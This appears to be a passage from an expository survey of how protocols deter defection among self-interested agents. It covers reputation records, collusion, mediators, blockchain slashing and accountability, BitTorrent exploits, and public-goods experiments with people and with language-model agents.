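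| Agents | Committed defectors on average | Δ | Rational agents send at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | No limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 50% of the time |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 1.6% |

The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so making agents more patient cannot help. Better monitoring cannot help either, because agents in an anonymous game cannot target a defector for punishment even if everyone sees every action.

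The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Deb and colleagues fix the size of the group, assume that everyone knows all the others to be rational, and then make the agents as patient as necessary. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow some chance of committed defectors and make the group large enough for one more to go unnoticed. Their limit does not apply to small groups where committed defectors are very unlikely. It also does not apply if agents know exactly how many committed defectors there are, because they could then detect an extra one.

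The second theorem seems more relevant to designers, because a system with thousands of users will almost certainly include some broken machines, and nobody will know how many.

Agents that recognise their partners may still defect if they meet each one too rarely. With 1,000 agents, β = 2 and δ = 0.99, a pair meets about once in 999 rounds, so all their future exchanges are worth only about 0.1 to each of them. Neither would give up a saving of 1 to protect them. Wolitzky reports that if committed defectors are possible and pairs meet too rarely, defection prevails even though agents know each other's names. An agent learns only one partner's action at each meeting, so keeping track of everyone takes too long. Gossip solves the problem because an agent can pass on its opinion of all the others at each meeting.

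### What a record has to contain

In a very large population, even gossip may not reach a defector's next partner in time. Online markets therefore attach a record to each agent, which its partner can see when they meet.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) considers a record that counts only how many times an agent has defected. An agent is in good standing while its count is below a limit K. Two agents cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect. The record has a small probability of counting a cooperative act as a defection.

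A flaw in this record is that an agent's count rises even when it follows the protocol by withholding from a partner in bad standing. Let x be what an agent loses in the future when its count rises by one. The agent will send to a partner that sends only if x is at least the saving from withholding, and it will punish a partner that withholds only if x is at most that saving. In the exchange game the saving is 1 in both cases, so x has to be exactly 1. The agent in the earlier five-agent example, which did not know whether to stay silent, faced the same problem.

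Clark and colleagues require strict equilibria, in which each agent strictly prefers the action the protocol prescribes, so small changes in payoffs do not break the equilibrium. In the exchange game, this requirement rules out any cooperation based on records of only an agent's own actions.

Cooperation is possible in games where defecting is more attractive against a defector than against a cooperator. Mobbing a predator is an example, since it is far more dangerous to do alone. Rescale the payoffs so that each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. When lives are long and errors rare, the counting protocol works if

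g < l/(1 + l),

and the largest share of agents that can cooperate is l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, this is about 71%.

The limit comes from agents who are one defection away from bad standing. If a share μ of the population is in good standing, such an agent can expect μ/(1 − μ) more successful exchanges before it meets a partner in bad standing. It must then defect, although this ends its own good standing. It will do so only if μ/(1 − μ) ≤ l, or equivalently μ ≤ l/(1 + l).

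If K is too low, errors eventually put nearly every long-lived agent in bad standing, but if it is too high, an agent with a clean record can defect many times before it is punished.

Most of these difficulties disappear when the record also includes what each partner did, as in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021). Withholding is then an offence only if the partner sent, so punishers keep their good standing, and cooperation becomes possible in any prisoner's dilemma, including the exchange game. Without errors, the threat of permanent bad standing deters defection when δ ≥ 1/β, the same condition as for two agents who always meet each other, and the size of the population no longer matters.

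To cope with errors, agents can return to good standing after a fixed number of meetings in which both sides withhold. With β = 2, two such meetings are enough if δ is a little above 0.62. If the record wrongly marks 1% of meetings as offences, about 2% of agents are serving a punishment at any time.

Clark and colleagues find that simple records can also work if agents have a punishment that nobody would want to use against a cooperator. Suppose either agent can call off a meeting, which gives both a small gain, but less than an exchange would. Agents can then call off meetings with known defectors, and the record has to count only defections.

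More information can make defection harder to punish. Wolitzky describes a result by Bhaskar and Thomas on lenders who see exactly when a borrower defaulted during the last T periods. A default from T periods ago is about to drop off the record, so lenders have no reason to refuse that borrower now. This in effect shortens the record to T − 1 periods, and the same argument shortens it again until nothing is left and lending collapses. Lending recovers if lenders see only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the last T periods.

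Records also have to be hard to alter. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models agents who can erase new entries from their records, as restaurants do when they pay customers to remove bad reviews. An agent can then defect, erase the entry and be no worse off than before. It cooperates only when a good entry would noticeably improve its prospects, so it has no reason to cooperate again once more good entries would not help. Pei proves that agents who live long enough almost never cooperate, however patient they are.

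### Starting again under a new name

An agent that can change its name can leave its bad record behind and return as a newcomer, so no punishment can make it worse off than a newcomer. Deterrence then requires newcomers to be worse off than established agents.

One way to deter defectors from changing their names is to treat newcomers worse than established agents. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, as Wolitzky describes it, newcomers always cooperate, while established agents sometimes defect against them. Suppose an agent counts as a newcomer for one round and always meets an established partner in that round. With β = 2 and δ = 0.9, a defector that changes its name saves 1 now and risks losing β in the next round. To make this unprofitable, established agents have to defect against at least 56% of newcomers, since 0.9 × 2 × 0.56 is about 1. Honest newcomers face the same risk, because nobody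 can tell them from returning defectors.

If partners can stay together for as long as they like, they can instead delay cooperation at the start. A defector that leaves for a new partner then has to wait again. With β = 2, a delay of two rounds is enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, the same condition as when A and B stopped exchanging for two rounds. At δ = 0.9, the delay reduces the value of every new relationship by 19%.

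Committed defectors are very harmful in anonymous groups, but they can be useful here. Wolitzky notes that if some of the unattached agents are committed defectors, but not too many, partners may be able to cooperate from the start, because anyone who leaves a cooperative partner risks being matched with a defector.

In *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers, 2011), newcomers face no explicit penalty, but they start with few partners. Each agent can set up a fixed number of links and also accepts links from others. In each round, it takes the same action toward all its partners. Agents cut links to partners who defect and know nothing about a new partner's past. A defector therefore has to rebuild its network every round, while a cooperator accumulates links that others have set up.

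Let δ be the chance that an agent survives to the next round. If everyone cooperates, an agent has on average two links for each one it sets up, its own and one from somebody else, and earns 2(β − 1) per round from them. A lone defector has only 2 − δ² links for each one it sets up, but gets β from each. Universal cooperation is therefore stable if

δ ≥ √(2/β).

With β = 3, δ must be at least about 0.82, far above the 0.33 that two permanent partners would need. At δ = 0.9, a cooperator earns 4 and a defector about 3.57.

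With β = 2, universal cooperation is impossible for any δ below 1, but cooperators and defectors can coexist. At δ = 0.95, the formulas of Immorlica and colleagues give a stable mix with about 68% cooperators. If defectors became more common, each would find fewer cooperators to exploit, and defectors would do worse than cooperators. Defectors also propose about three quarters of all new links, because they must replace their links every round. Cooperators still accept proposals, because a link to a defector lasts only one round, while a link to another cooperator lasts until one of them dies.

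## Groups that deviate together, and the forfeiting of deposits

Nearly all the protocols described so far deter an agent that deviates alone. But one person may run several of a system's machines, and separate participants may agree to cheat together.

### Cutting off the news

Suppose A meets B in round 1 and C in round 2, C meets D in round 3, and D meets B in round 4. If B withholds from A, A can tell C, C can tell D, and D can punish B. The news never passes through B, so the meeting in round 4 is a punishment opportunity. But if B and C are working together, C tells D nothing, and D treats B as if it had cooperated. Vilaça's protocols leave agents indifferent about passing on reports, so B can bribe C to stay silent with a tiny share of what it saved by withholding.

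Vilaça and Rodrigues leave collusion as an open question. They conjecture that their protocols would resist it if news could always travel by a route that avoids the whole coalition, not just the defector. In the example, a meeting between A and D in round 3 would provide such a route.

To withstand a coalition of k agents, the protocol that punishes with garbage would presumably need each round's network to stay connected when any k agents are removed. A ring would no longer be enough, because two colluders who aren't neighbours can cut it in two.

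However, better routes do not seem to be enough for that protocol, because an accomplice can also fail to punish. Suppose B withholds from A and, when the punishment is due, has three neighbours, including its accomplice C. Each neighbour should send garbage with probability 1/3. C never does, so B receives only two thirds of the punishment on average, but the other agents still cancel the whole debt. If β is below 1.5, B gains by defecting, however patient it is.

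C could also spread a false report that B's message reached A. Agents keep the first report they receive about a meeting, so those who heard from C first would ignore a true report that came later. Signed reports would prevent this.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

A coalition can do less damage if every pair of agents has a private channel, because no agent can then cut another off from the rest. The coalition's members can still lie, or tell different agents different things. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern compared this setting with one where the agents have a mediator they all trust.

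Many problems are easy with a mediator. If agents have to agree on a value, each can send its preference to the mediator, which tells everyone what the majority prefers. The question is when agents can reach the same equilibrium just by talking among themselves. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the messages are free and commit nobody to anything.

The equilibrium must be (k, t)-robust, which roughly means it withstands up to k agents who deviate together for their own gain and up to t others who may do anything. The t agents might be malicious, or they might have goals the designer doesn't know about.

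The number of agents required depends on whether they have a punishment strategy. Such a strategy leaves every agent worse off than in the equilibrium as long as all but m of them follow it, whatever the other m do. Suppose ten agents all exchange values with each other every round, with β = 2. Each earns 9 per round. If seven of them stop sending to anyone, the other three can still exchange among themselves, but they earn only 2 each. Withholding from everyone is therefore a punishment strategy against coalitions of three.

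Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, give the thresholds for synchronous systems, where every message arrives within a known time limit, as it does in Vilaça and Rodrigues's rounds. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, extend the analysis to asynchronous systems, where every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time. With n agents in total, these numbers are enough:

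| Timing | Punishment strategy | Condition | Agents needed if k = 2 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | No | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| Synchronous | Yes | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Asynchronous | No | n > 4k + 4t | 13 |
| Asynchronous | Yes | n > 3k + 4t | 11 |

The thresholds with a punishment strategy also require knowing the utilities of the k agents. Abraham and colleagues prove that the thresholds in the synchronous case can't be lowered in general, although some games need fewer agents.

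A punishment strategy reduces the number of agents needed because the honest agents no longer need to be able to finish the job without the coalition. If a member holds back information, the others can punish everyone instead, and this threat deters the coalition. With three agents and no malicious ones, replacing the mediator requires a punishment strategy in general. Abraham and colleagues show that no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every such game, because the punishment stops being effective at some point before the end. They point out that an earlier three-agent construction by Ben-Porath used a bounded number of rounds and so cannot be correct.

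In an asynchronous system, an honest agent may wait forever for a message without learning whether a colluder withheld it or the network is slow. The lower thresholds for these systems rely on each agent leaving something like a will, with instructions to punish on its behalf if the talking never ends. A colluder that causes a deadlock therefore triggers its own punishment. If the game instead assigns a default action to agents who never decide, Abraham and colleagues find that a punishment strategy does not seem to help unless that default is itself a punishment.

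By definition, the punishment also hurts the agents who carry it out, so they might prefer to let a deviation pass, as with the threat to abort in Halpern and Vilaça's consensus protocol. Ben-Porath's version of a punishment strategy, as Abraham and colleagues describe it, requires an equilibrium that is worse for the agents than the one they are trying to reach. If the punishment is an equilibrium, no single agent gains by refusing to carry it out.

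Signatures help a great deal because they let an agent prove to others what a colluder told it. If all agents can check each other's signatures, and the designer accepts that a deviator might gain a tiny amount, any n above k + t is enough. Four agents, rather than ten, could then replace the mediator in the example.

### Deposits and contradictory votes

The punishments described so far take away something that a defector would have received later. If agents post deposits in advance, the others can punish a defector by taking its deposit, even if they never meet it again. A defector can't escape by changing its name, because the new name needs a new deposit.

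Many blockchains work this way. Participants called validators lock up some of the system's currency, known as their stake, and vote on which block of transactions to add next. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have signed votes for it. These votes form a certificate that anyone can check. If a validator breaks certain rules, the system takes part or all of its stake, a penalty called slashing.

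Slashing is mainly meant to prevent double spends, in which a buyer pays for something in one final block while a second, conflicting final block sends the same money elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 validators with equal stakes, so a certificate needs 67 votes. Two conflicting certificates contain 134 votes, so at least 34 validators must have signed both. If the protocol forbids voting for both blocks, their signatures prove that they all broke the rule.

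Protocols that guarantee this kind of proof have accountable safety. Safety means that honest participants never end up with conflicting records. If safety fails in such a protocol, the evidence must identify a substantial share of the participants as culprits without ever implicating an honest one.

Two votes for different blocks don't always prove misconduct, because validators vote in successive attempts and an honest validator may have good reason to support a different block in a later one. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) therefore rates protocols by how many culprits an investigator can identify after an attack, and by how many participants can be faulty before this becomes impossible. For the protocols it covers, the limit is about two thirds of the participants. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) reports that a suitable protocol can identify culprits even if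 all but two participants are faulty.

A contradiction between two parties is less useful than one party contradicting itself. In *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), companies in a supply chain post bonds and sign claims about the goods they handle. The system takes a company's bond automatically only if two of that company's own claims are enough to show that it is at fault. If a supplier reports shipping 100 crates and the buyer reports receiving 90, either could be lying, so the system passes the evidence to people outside it. C faces the same difficulty when A says that B sent nothing over a private link.

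### Making only the attackers pay

Identifying attackers is of little use if they have already sold their stake, or if the penalty also falls on honest participants. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) ask when a protocol can guarantee that attackers who create conflicting records lose some of their investment while honest participants lose nothing.

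Bitcoin can't offer this guarantee because its participants compete with specialised machines and post no deposits. After a double spend, the currency might lose value, or users might change the software so that existing machines become useless. Either would hurt honest machine owners as much as the attackers.

Collective losses also do little to deter bribery, as Budish and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Deb and others. A small validator loses if the currency collapses, whether or not it takes part in the attack, but it gets the bribe only if it takes part. A penalty aimed at individuals changes this calculation.

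Budish and colleagues find that a targeted penalty depends on the timing of messages and on whether honest participants are always online. In the usual case, where a protocol must keep working as long as faulty participants hold less than a third of the stake, their results come to this:

| Messages | Honest participants | No protocol can guarantee a targeted penalty if attackers hold |
|---|---|---|
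| Arrive within a known limit | May be offline | Half or more |
| May take arbitrarily long during an initial period of unknown length | Always online | A third or more |
| Arrive within a known limit, which may be long | Always online | Two thirds or more |

The timing in the second row is called partially synchronous, which means the network is asynchronous at first and becomes synchronous at a time no one knows in advance.

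To see why the first case fails, suppose two groups, X and Y, have equal resources. The protocol has to keep working when many participants are offline, so a group that never hears from the other must carry on without it. X ignores Y and builds its own record in secret, while Y builds another. When X publishes its record, a newcomer sees two groups that have apparently heard nothing from each other. If the protocol penalised X in this case, it would also penalise X when Y was the group that hid its record.

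The third result is positive when attackers hold less than two thirds of the stake. Budish and colleagues construct a protocol that guarantees a targeted penalty in that case. The attackers forfeit at least a third of all the stake, so those who hold 40% keep at most a sixth of their investment, while those who hold 60% keep up to 44%. The larger coalition can keep more because creating conflicting records takes only a third of the stake, so its other members can vote honestly and keep their deposits.

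A designer can extend the guarantee to larger coalitions by requiring more votes for each block. If a block needs 80% of the votes, the protocol can penalise any coalition with less than 80% of the stake, but a coalition with just 20% can halt it.

In these theorems, Budish and colleagues treat each participant as either honest or malicious, without modeling why anyone attacks, and show that the malicious ones lose something. An attack would still be profitable if the attackers could steal more than they forfeit.

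### Withdrawing before the evidence arrives

In the partially synchronous case, attackers can avoid forfeiting their deposits by leaving. Suppose groups X, Y and Z each hold a third of the stake, only Y is dishonest, and messages between X and Z are badly delayed. Y votes with X for one block and with Z for another, telling each group that it has heard nothing from the other. Each block gets two thirds of the votes.

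X now holds one certificate and Z holds the other. Neither proves anything by itself, and it may be a long time before anyone sees both. Meanwhile, the members of Y sell their stake. By the time someone can compare the certificates, which together identify the culprits perfectly, there is no stake left to forfeit.

This resembles the need for timely punishments in changing networks, except that it doesn't depend on discounting. A deposit stops deterring its owner once the owner can withdraw it, however patient the owner is.

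The remedy is to delay withdrawals long enough for news of an attack to spread first. Budish and colleagues use two time limits. Messages normally arrive within a short limit, perhaps a second. In an emergency, participants can still reach each other within a much longer limit, perhaps a week, if necessary by means other than the network. Validators must wait longer than this emergency limit to withdraw their stake. The protocol runs at normal speed most of the time, and only withdrawals and recovery from an attack are slow.

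The evidence must still reach all honest validators before the wait ends. The protocol is based on Tendermint, in which validators vote on each block in two stages. Budish and colleagues show that two stages do not guarantee that the evidence arrives in time, but three do, as long as attackers hold less than two thirds of the stake.

Honest validators must then agree on a new record in which the culprits have lost their stake, while the remaining attackers try to stop them. Restarting the normal voting procedure would not always work. If attackers hold five ninths of the stake and lose three ninths, they still have a third of what remains, enough to block a procedure that needs two thirds. Budish and colleagues use a slower recovery procedure that needs only an honest majority. Since honest validators start with more than a third of the stake, they hold more than half of it once the culprits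 have lost theirs.

### Blame for silence

A coalition with a third of the stake can also stop a blockchain by not voting, which leaves no contradictory signatures. This violates liveness, the property that every transaction eventually goes through. Accountable liveness requires that if transactions don't go through in time, the evidence identifies culprits without implicating anyone honest.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that this is harder than accountable safety. It is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half the time over any long enough period and attackers control fewer than half of the participants. In their procedure, participants blame each other whenever an attempt to add a block fails.

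Suppose there are 60 participants, of whom at most 29 are faulty, and a long series of attempts has failed. The network was working in more than half of them, but nobody knows which. The protocol ensures that in those attempts a majority blames at least 20 of the faulty participants and never blames an honest one. (This holds only if an honest participant leads the attempt, so the full protocol groups attempts together to make an honest leader likely.)

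An obvious rule is to convict anyone whom a majority blamed in more than half the attempts. This never convicts an honest participant, but the guilty can avoid it by taking turns. If 29 of them share out 20 places in each attempt, and the network was working in 51% of attempts, each may be blamed only about 35% of the time. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore discard some of the attempts before applying the rule:

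1. Keep an attempt only if the majority blamed at least 20 participants in it, and if at least 10 of these were also blamed in each of at least half of all the attempts.
2. Every attempt with a working network passes this test. Any two of them share at least 20 + 20 − 29, or 11, blamed participants.
3. Any other attempt that passes must share at least 10 blamed participants with an attempt in which the network was working. Those 10 are therefore faulty.
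4. More than half of the attempts kept had a working network, so on average each one has at least 15 faulty participants blamed in it. There are at most 29 faulty participants, so at least one of them was blamed in more than half of the attempts kept.

An honest participant can be blamed only in attempts made while the network was failing. These are fewer than half of the attempts kept, so the rule still never convicts an honest participant.

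The full protocol can identify many more culprits, though fewer as the network becomes less reliable. With 300 participants, up to 120 of them faulty, and a network that fails up to a third of the time, it can identify nearly 80 culprits. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that the usual kind of voting protocol can't do better in this case.

PeerReview could only mark a silent machine as suspect. Here the designer assumes a limit on how often messages are late, so repeated silence counts as proof. But if the network delays messages more often than the designer assumed, the procedure could convict honest participants.

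### What a validator can lose in Ethereum

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, slashes validators for contradicting themselves. eth2book's *Part 2*, a guide by Benjamin Edgington, lists the offences: proposing two blocks for the same position, casting two different votes for the same checkpoint, and casting a vote whose span encloses that of an earlier one. The last rule covers contradictions between votes cast at different times.

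The first penalty is now very small. It used to be 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) on the standard deposit of 32 ETH. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* reports that the upgrade cut it to 1/4096. That is about 0.008 ETH on a deposit of 32 ETH and 0.5 ETH on the largest deposit allowed, 2,048 ETH.

A second penalty follows 18 days later, and it depends on how many others were slashed. The system adds up all the stake belonging to validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. Each of them then loses three times that share of its own stake, up to the whole of it. For a deposit of 32 ETH, the formula gives:

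| Share of all stake slashed within the 36 days | Second penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.096 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more | 32 ETH |

A validator that contradicts itself alone loses almost none of its deposit, while a coalition large enough to create conflicting final blocks loses all of its members' deposits. The exchange protocols, by contrast, required at least one full punishment for each defection, because every withheld message harmed somebody. A lone validator's double vote does little harm and is usually an accident.

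*Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* gives another reason for linking the penalties. A large operator may split its stake among many accounts that look unrelated, but one mistake tends to affect all of them at once. The operator then pays more than the same number of independent validators would, and nobody has to prove that the accounts belong together.

After an offence, the validator's remaining stake stays locked for about 36 days, during which the system treats the validator as absent. According to eth2book, this cost up to about 0.08 ETH when there were 500,000 validators, which is ten times the present first penalty on a standard deposit. If the chain has stopped finalising blocks, absent validators lose much more through Ethereum's "inactivity leak". Budish and colleagues see these leaks as a way of enforcing the assumption that honest validators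 stay online, and Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden see their results as a rigorous basis for the leaks.

Most slashings have resulted from carelessness. Edgington attributes all but one of those he knows of to operators who ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps as a backup. In September 2025 the system slashed 40 validators, most of them connected to the operator Ankr, for conflicting votes. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports a loss of about 0.3 ETH for one of them. Despite the headline, that is less than 1% of even a standard deposit. These cases show that the system catches accidents, but not whether the larger penalties deter attacks, because nobody has yet incurred penalties on that scale.

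Someone also has to report each offence. Anyone can check a pair of contradictory signatures, so Ethereum can reward reports without trusting the accuser. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* says the rewards are deliberately tiny, to discourage spam. The whole reward goes to the validator proposing the next block because, as eth2book explains, the proposer could copy someone else's report and claim it anyway. Whoever finds the evidence may get nothing. The system therefore relies on volunteers to look for offences, though one volunteer is enough.

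### When the coalition controls the punishment

A slashing penalty takes effect only when validators include it in a final block, and those validators may be the ones who deserve it. Larger deposits can't fix this weakness. In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) study the consequences when validators are rational and can look for partners before they attack.

Chung and Liu-Zhang show that slashing is not guaranteed to deter validators from attacking together. The usual argument for slashing is that a validator would have to incriminate itself before finding out whether others would join. In their model, however, taking part in an attack is an equilibrium for rational validators even if they don't know beforehand how many others are willing. A coalition that is too small never exposes itself to a penalty, and one that is large enough can keep the penalty from taking effect. The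 result holds for any positive gain from the attack, however small compared with the deposits. Rewards for informers do not necessarily break up the coalition.

B and C did much the same on a small scale when C hid B's defection from D. In both cases, each member would face punishment if it acted alone, but the group escapes because the punishment depends on its own members.

The coalition must be very large, because it needs enough power to decide by itself which transactions become final. Creating conflicting records takes less power. Where a block requires two thirds of the votes, a coalition with two thirds of the stake can decide this, and the guarantee of Budish and colleagues also ends at that threshold. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised, and they leave out the possibility that an attack would reduce the value of the currency, including the attackers' own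 stake. That loss might deter a coalition that held most of the stake, although it would hurt everyone else too.

Ordinary collateral does not have this problem, because a borrower has no say in whether the bank seizes it. Chung and Liu-Zhang suggest that the only effective recourse after such an attack may be an authority the coalition doesn't control. A court could order the attackers to pay, or the users could agree to abandon the attackers' version of the record and continue from one in which the attackers have lost their deposits.

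## Tests in file-sharing systems, human experiments and AI agents

Researchers can test whether a protocol deters defection by building an agent that defects and comparing its results with those of agents that follow the protocol. If the defector does better, the protocol is not an equilibrium. Tests can refute an equilibrium much more easily than they can confirm one, because another deviation might succeed even if the tested one fails.

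### Clients built to exploit BitTorrent

BitTorrent users who want the same file trade pieces of it. The standard client uploads mainly to the few peers that have recently sent it the most, and divides its upload capacity about equally among them. This is a form of direct reciprocity, since a peer that sends too little loses its place in that group.

The equal division lets a peer profit by deviating. Suppose client A splits 100 units per second equally among four peers, and a peer must send A at least 10 units per second to be one of the four. A peer that sends 30 gets 25 back, and so does a peer that sends 10. The first peer could send A 20 fewer units and still get 25, and it could use those 20 to win a place with other clients.

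BitTyrant is a client designed to exploit this. On real downloads, it gave a user with an upload capacity of 1 megabit per second a median performance gain of 70%. Users at every capacity could download faster while uploading less, whether or not others had switched, so following the standard BitTorrent protocol is not an equilibrium. Users who kept the standard client could suffer, because that client had relied on some peers uploading more than they needed to.

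*BitTorrent is an Auction* proposes that each client divide its upload capacity among its peers in proportion to what each one sends it. A client with 100 units to upload that receives 30, 30, 30 and 10 units from four peers would send back the same amounts, so a peer that sent less would receive less. The paper proves that this client is strategy-proof in a game-theoretic model, meaning that no user gains by deviating from it. In tests on a local cluster, on the research network PlanetLab and on live downloads, the client also downloaded faster against both standard clients and BitTyrant.

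The same experiments revealed another kind of deviation, in which a client keeps its neighbours interested in trading for longer by under-reporting which pieces it holds. A rule for dividing bandwidth fairly does not by itself prevent such false reports.

A BitTorrent user who receives less data can wait longer for the file, but late data is useless in a live stream. Li and colleagues therefore designed *BAR Gossip* to guarantee predictable throughput and low latency even when some participants are selfish and others malicious, which is a harder goal than BitTorrent's.

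### People who punish at their own expense

A BitTorrent client that stops uploading to a free-rider saves bandwidth. Economists have often studied punishment that instead requires the punisher to give something up for no direct return.

In a common version, groups of four play ten rounds. Each round, every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. Players can then see what the others contributed and assign punishment points, each of which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

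A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other three assigns two punishment points, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and each punisher pays 2. That loss is large enough to deter free-riding, but everyone knows which round is the last. Players who cared only about tokens would reason backward from that round and never punish or contribute.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human results from Fehr and Gächter and from Herrmann and colleagues as a benchmark for language models. In those results, people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

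The threat worked even though players who cared only about tokens would have no reason to carry it out. Some people evidently want to punish free-riders for its own sake, which makes the threat credible without any future reward. But Herrmann and colleagues found that people in some societies also punished high contributors. Teo says this may be retaliation by free-riders who had been punished earlier.

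People also choose to join groups where others can punish them. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, players decided in each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. By the final rounds, about 93% chose the group with sanctions. Average contributions were 18.3 tokens out of 20, and players punished each other 1.66 times for every reward they gave.

Exclusion also raises contributions. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes a human experiment in which players contributed most when they could both gossip about each other and ostracise someone. Ostracism can make cooperation worthwhile for players who care only about money, because it costs the offender future earnings, unlike a fine in the last round.

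### Language models that can fine one another

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave a version of Gürerk's game to language models. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, agents had 20 extra tokens that they could keep or spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave the target 1 token or took away 3. The agents got new labels every round, so they could not track an offender across rounds.

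In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing keeps its 20 tokens and receives about 4.6 less from the pot, for a net gain of 15.4. If each of the other six spent one token to punish it, it would lose 18, which is enough to deter free-riding. But each would rather leave the punishing to the others.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
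|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final periods) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The most cooperative models hardly punished, and GPT-4o never did. Their agents mostly rewarded each other, which moves tokens between agents without reducing the group's total. Rewards can deter free-riding if agents withhold them from free-riders, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test what an agent would have lost by contributing less. Every group also had the option of sanctions, so the results don't show how much the same models would have contributed without that option.

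Where agents punished more, they lost a lot of their earnings. With contributions of 12.6, o3-mini at high effort would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. It earned 37, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, so the gap implies about 2.6 punishments per agent per round. However, this model had only one run, while most of the others had five.

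The paper's title refers to the poor performance of o1-mini and other reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the contrast with non-reasoning models has since faded. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. Of the six models they tested, only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games.

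Teo's experiment does include a comparison without punishment. It uses the ten-round game with groups of four and six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 24 groups for each combination of settings. The option to punish slightly lowered final-round contributions at every size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
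| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |

One reason is that the agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion), agents that contributed more received more punishment. Being punished in one round had almost no effect on whom an agent punished in the next, so this was not retaliation. Only the largest model aimed its punishments at low contributors, but its contributions did not rise either. Some answers were unreadable, and Teo's software counted them as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

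*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that language-model agents agreed on by discussion with rules produced by an evolutionary search. In 30 discussions across three environments, the agents proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose. No agent proposed that agents should pay to punish one another, but the evolutionary search did produce a rule for punishment by peers.

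### Exclusion, records and changing partners

Agents have done better with exclusion than with fines. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models*, a model with a persona and instructions to consider what others were thinking did not reproduce the extra effect of ostracism seen in people. When the researchers added strategic reasoning, contributions fell over time in the basic game and rose when agents could gossip and ostracise, as they had among people.

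*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites a similar result by Fu and colleagues, who let agents cut links to defectors and build up reputations. Cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85%. Since the agents could do both, the result doesn't separate the effect of exclusion from that of reputation.

In their own experiment, Ng and Shen put 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, in a barter market for 200 rounds. Each agent makes one good at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit of the other two goods it consumes. An agent that receives an offer can take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen compare eight arrangements, including costly sanctions and the right to cut links, and introduce up to 16 more agents programmed to cause trouble.

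The most resilient arrangement was a mediator, run by the simulation, that carries out trades for agents who delegate to it. Even attackers with prompts refined over six versions reduced honest agents' utility by only 13.3%. When both sides delegate and the mediator is set to complete their trade, neither can withhold its goods, so the mediator protects trade mainly by preventing defection rather than punishing it.

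*CoopEval* compares mediation with repeated exchange and reputation, using six models and four games. One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, the same as the exchange game with β = 2. After each round, play continues with probability 0.8, well above the 0.5 that a grim trigger needs in that game. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over all four games:

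| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After better-earning models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's recent rounds | 32% | not calculated |
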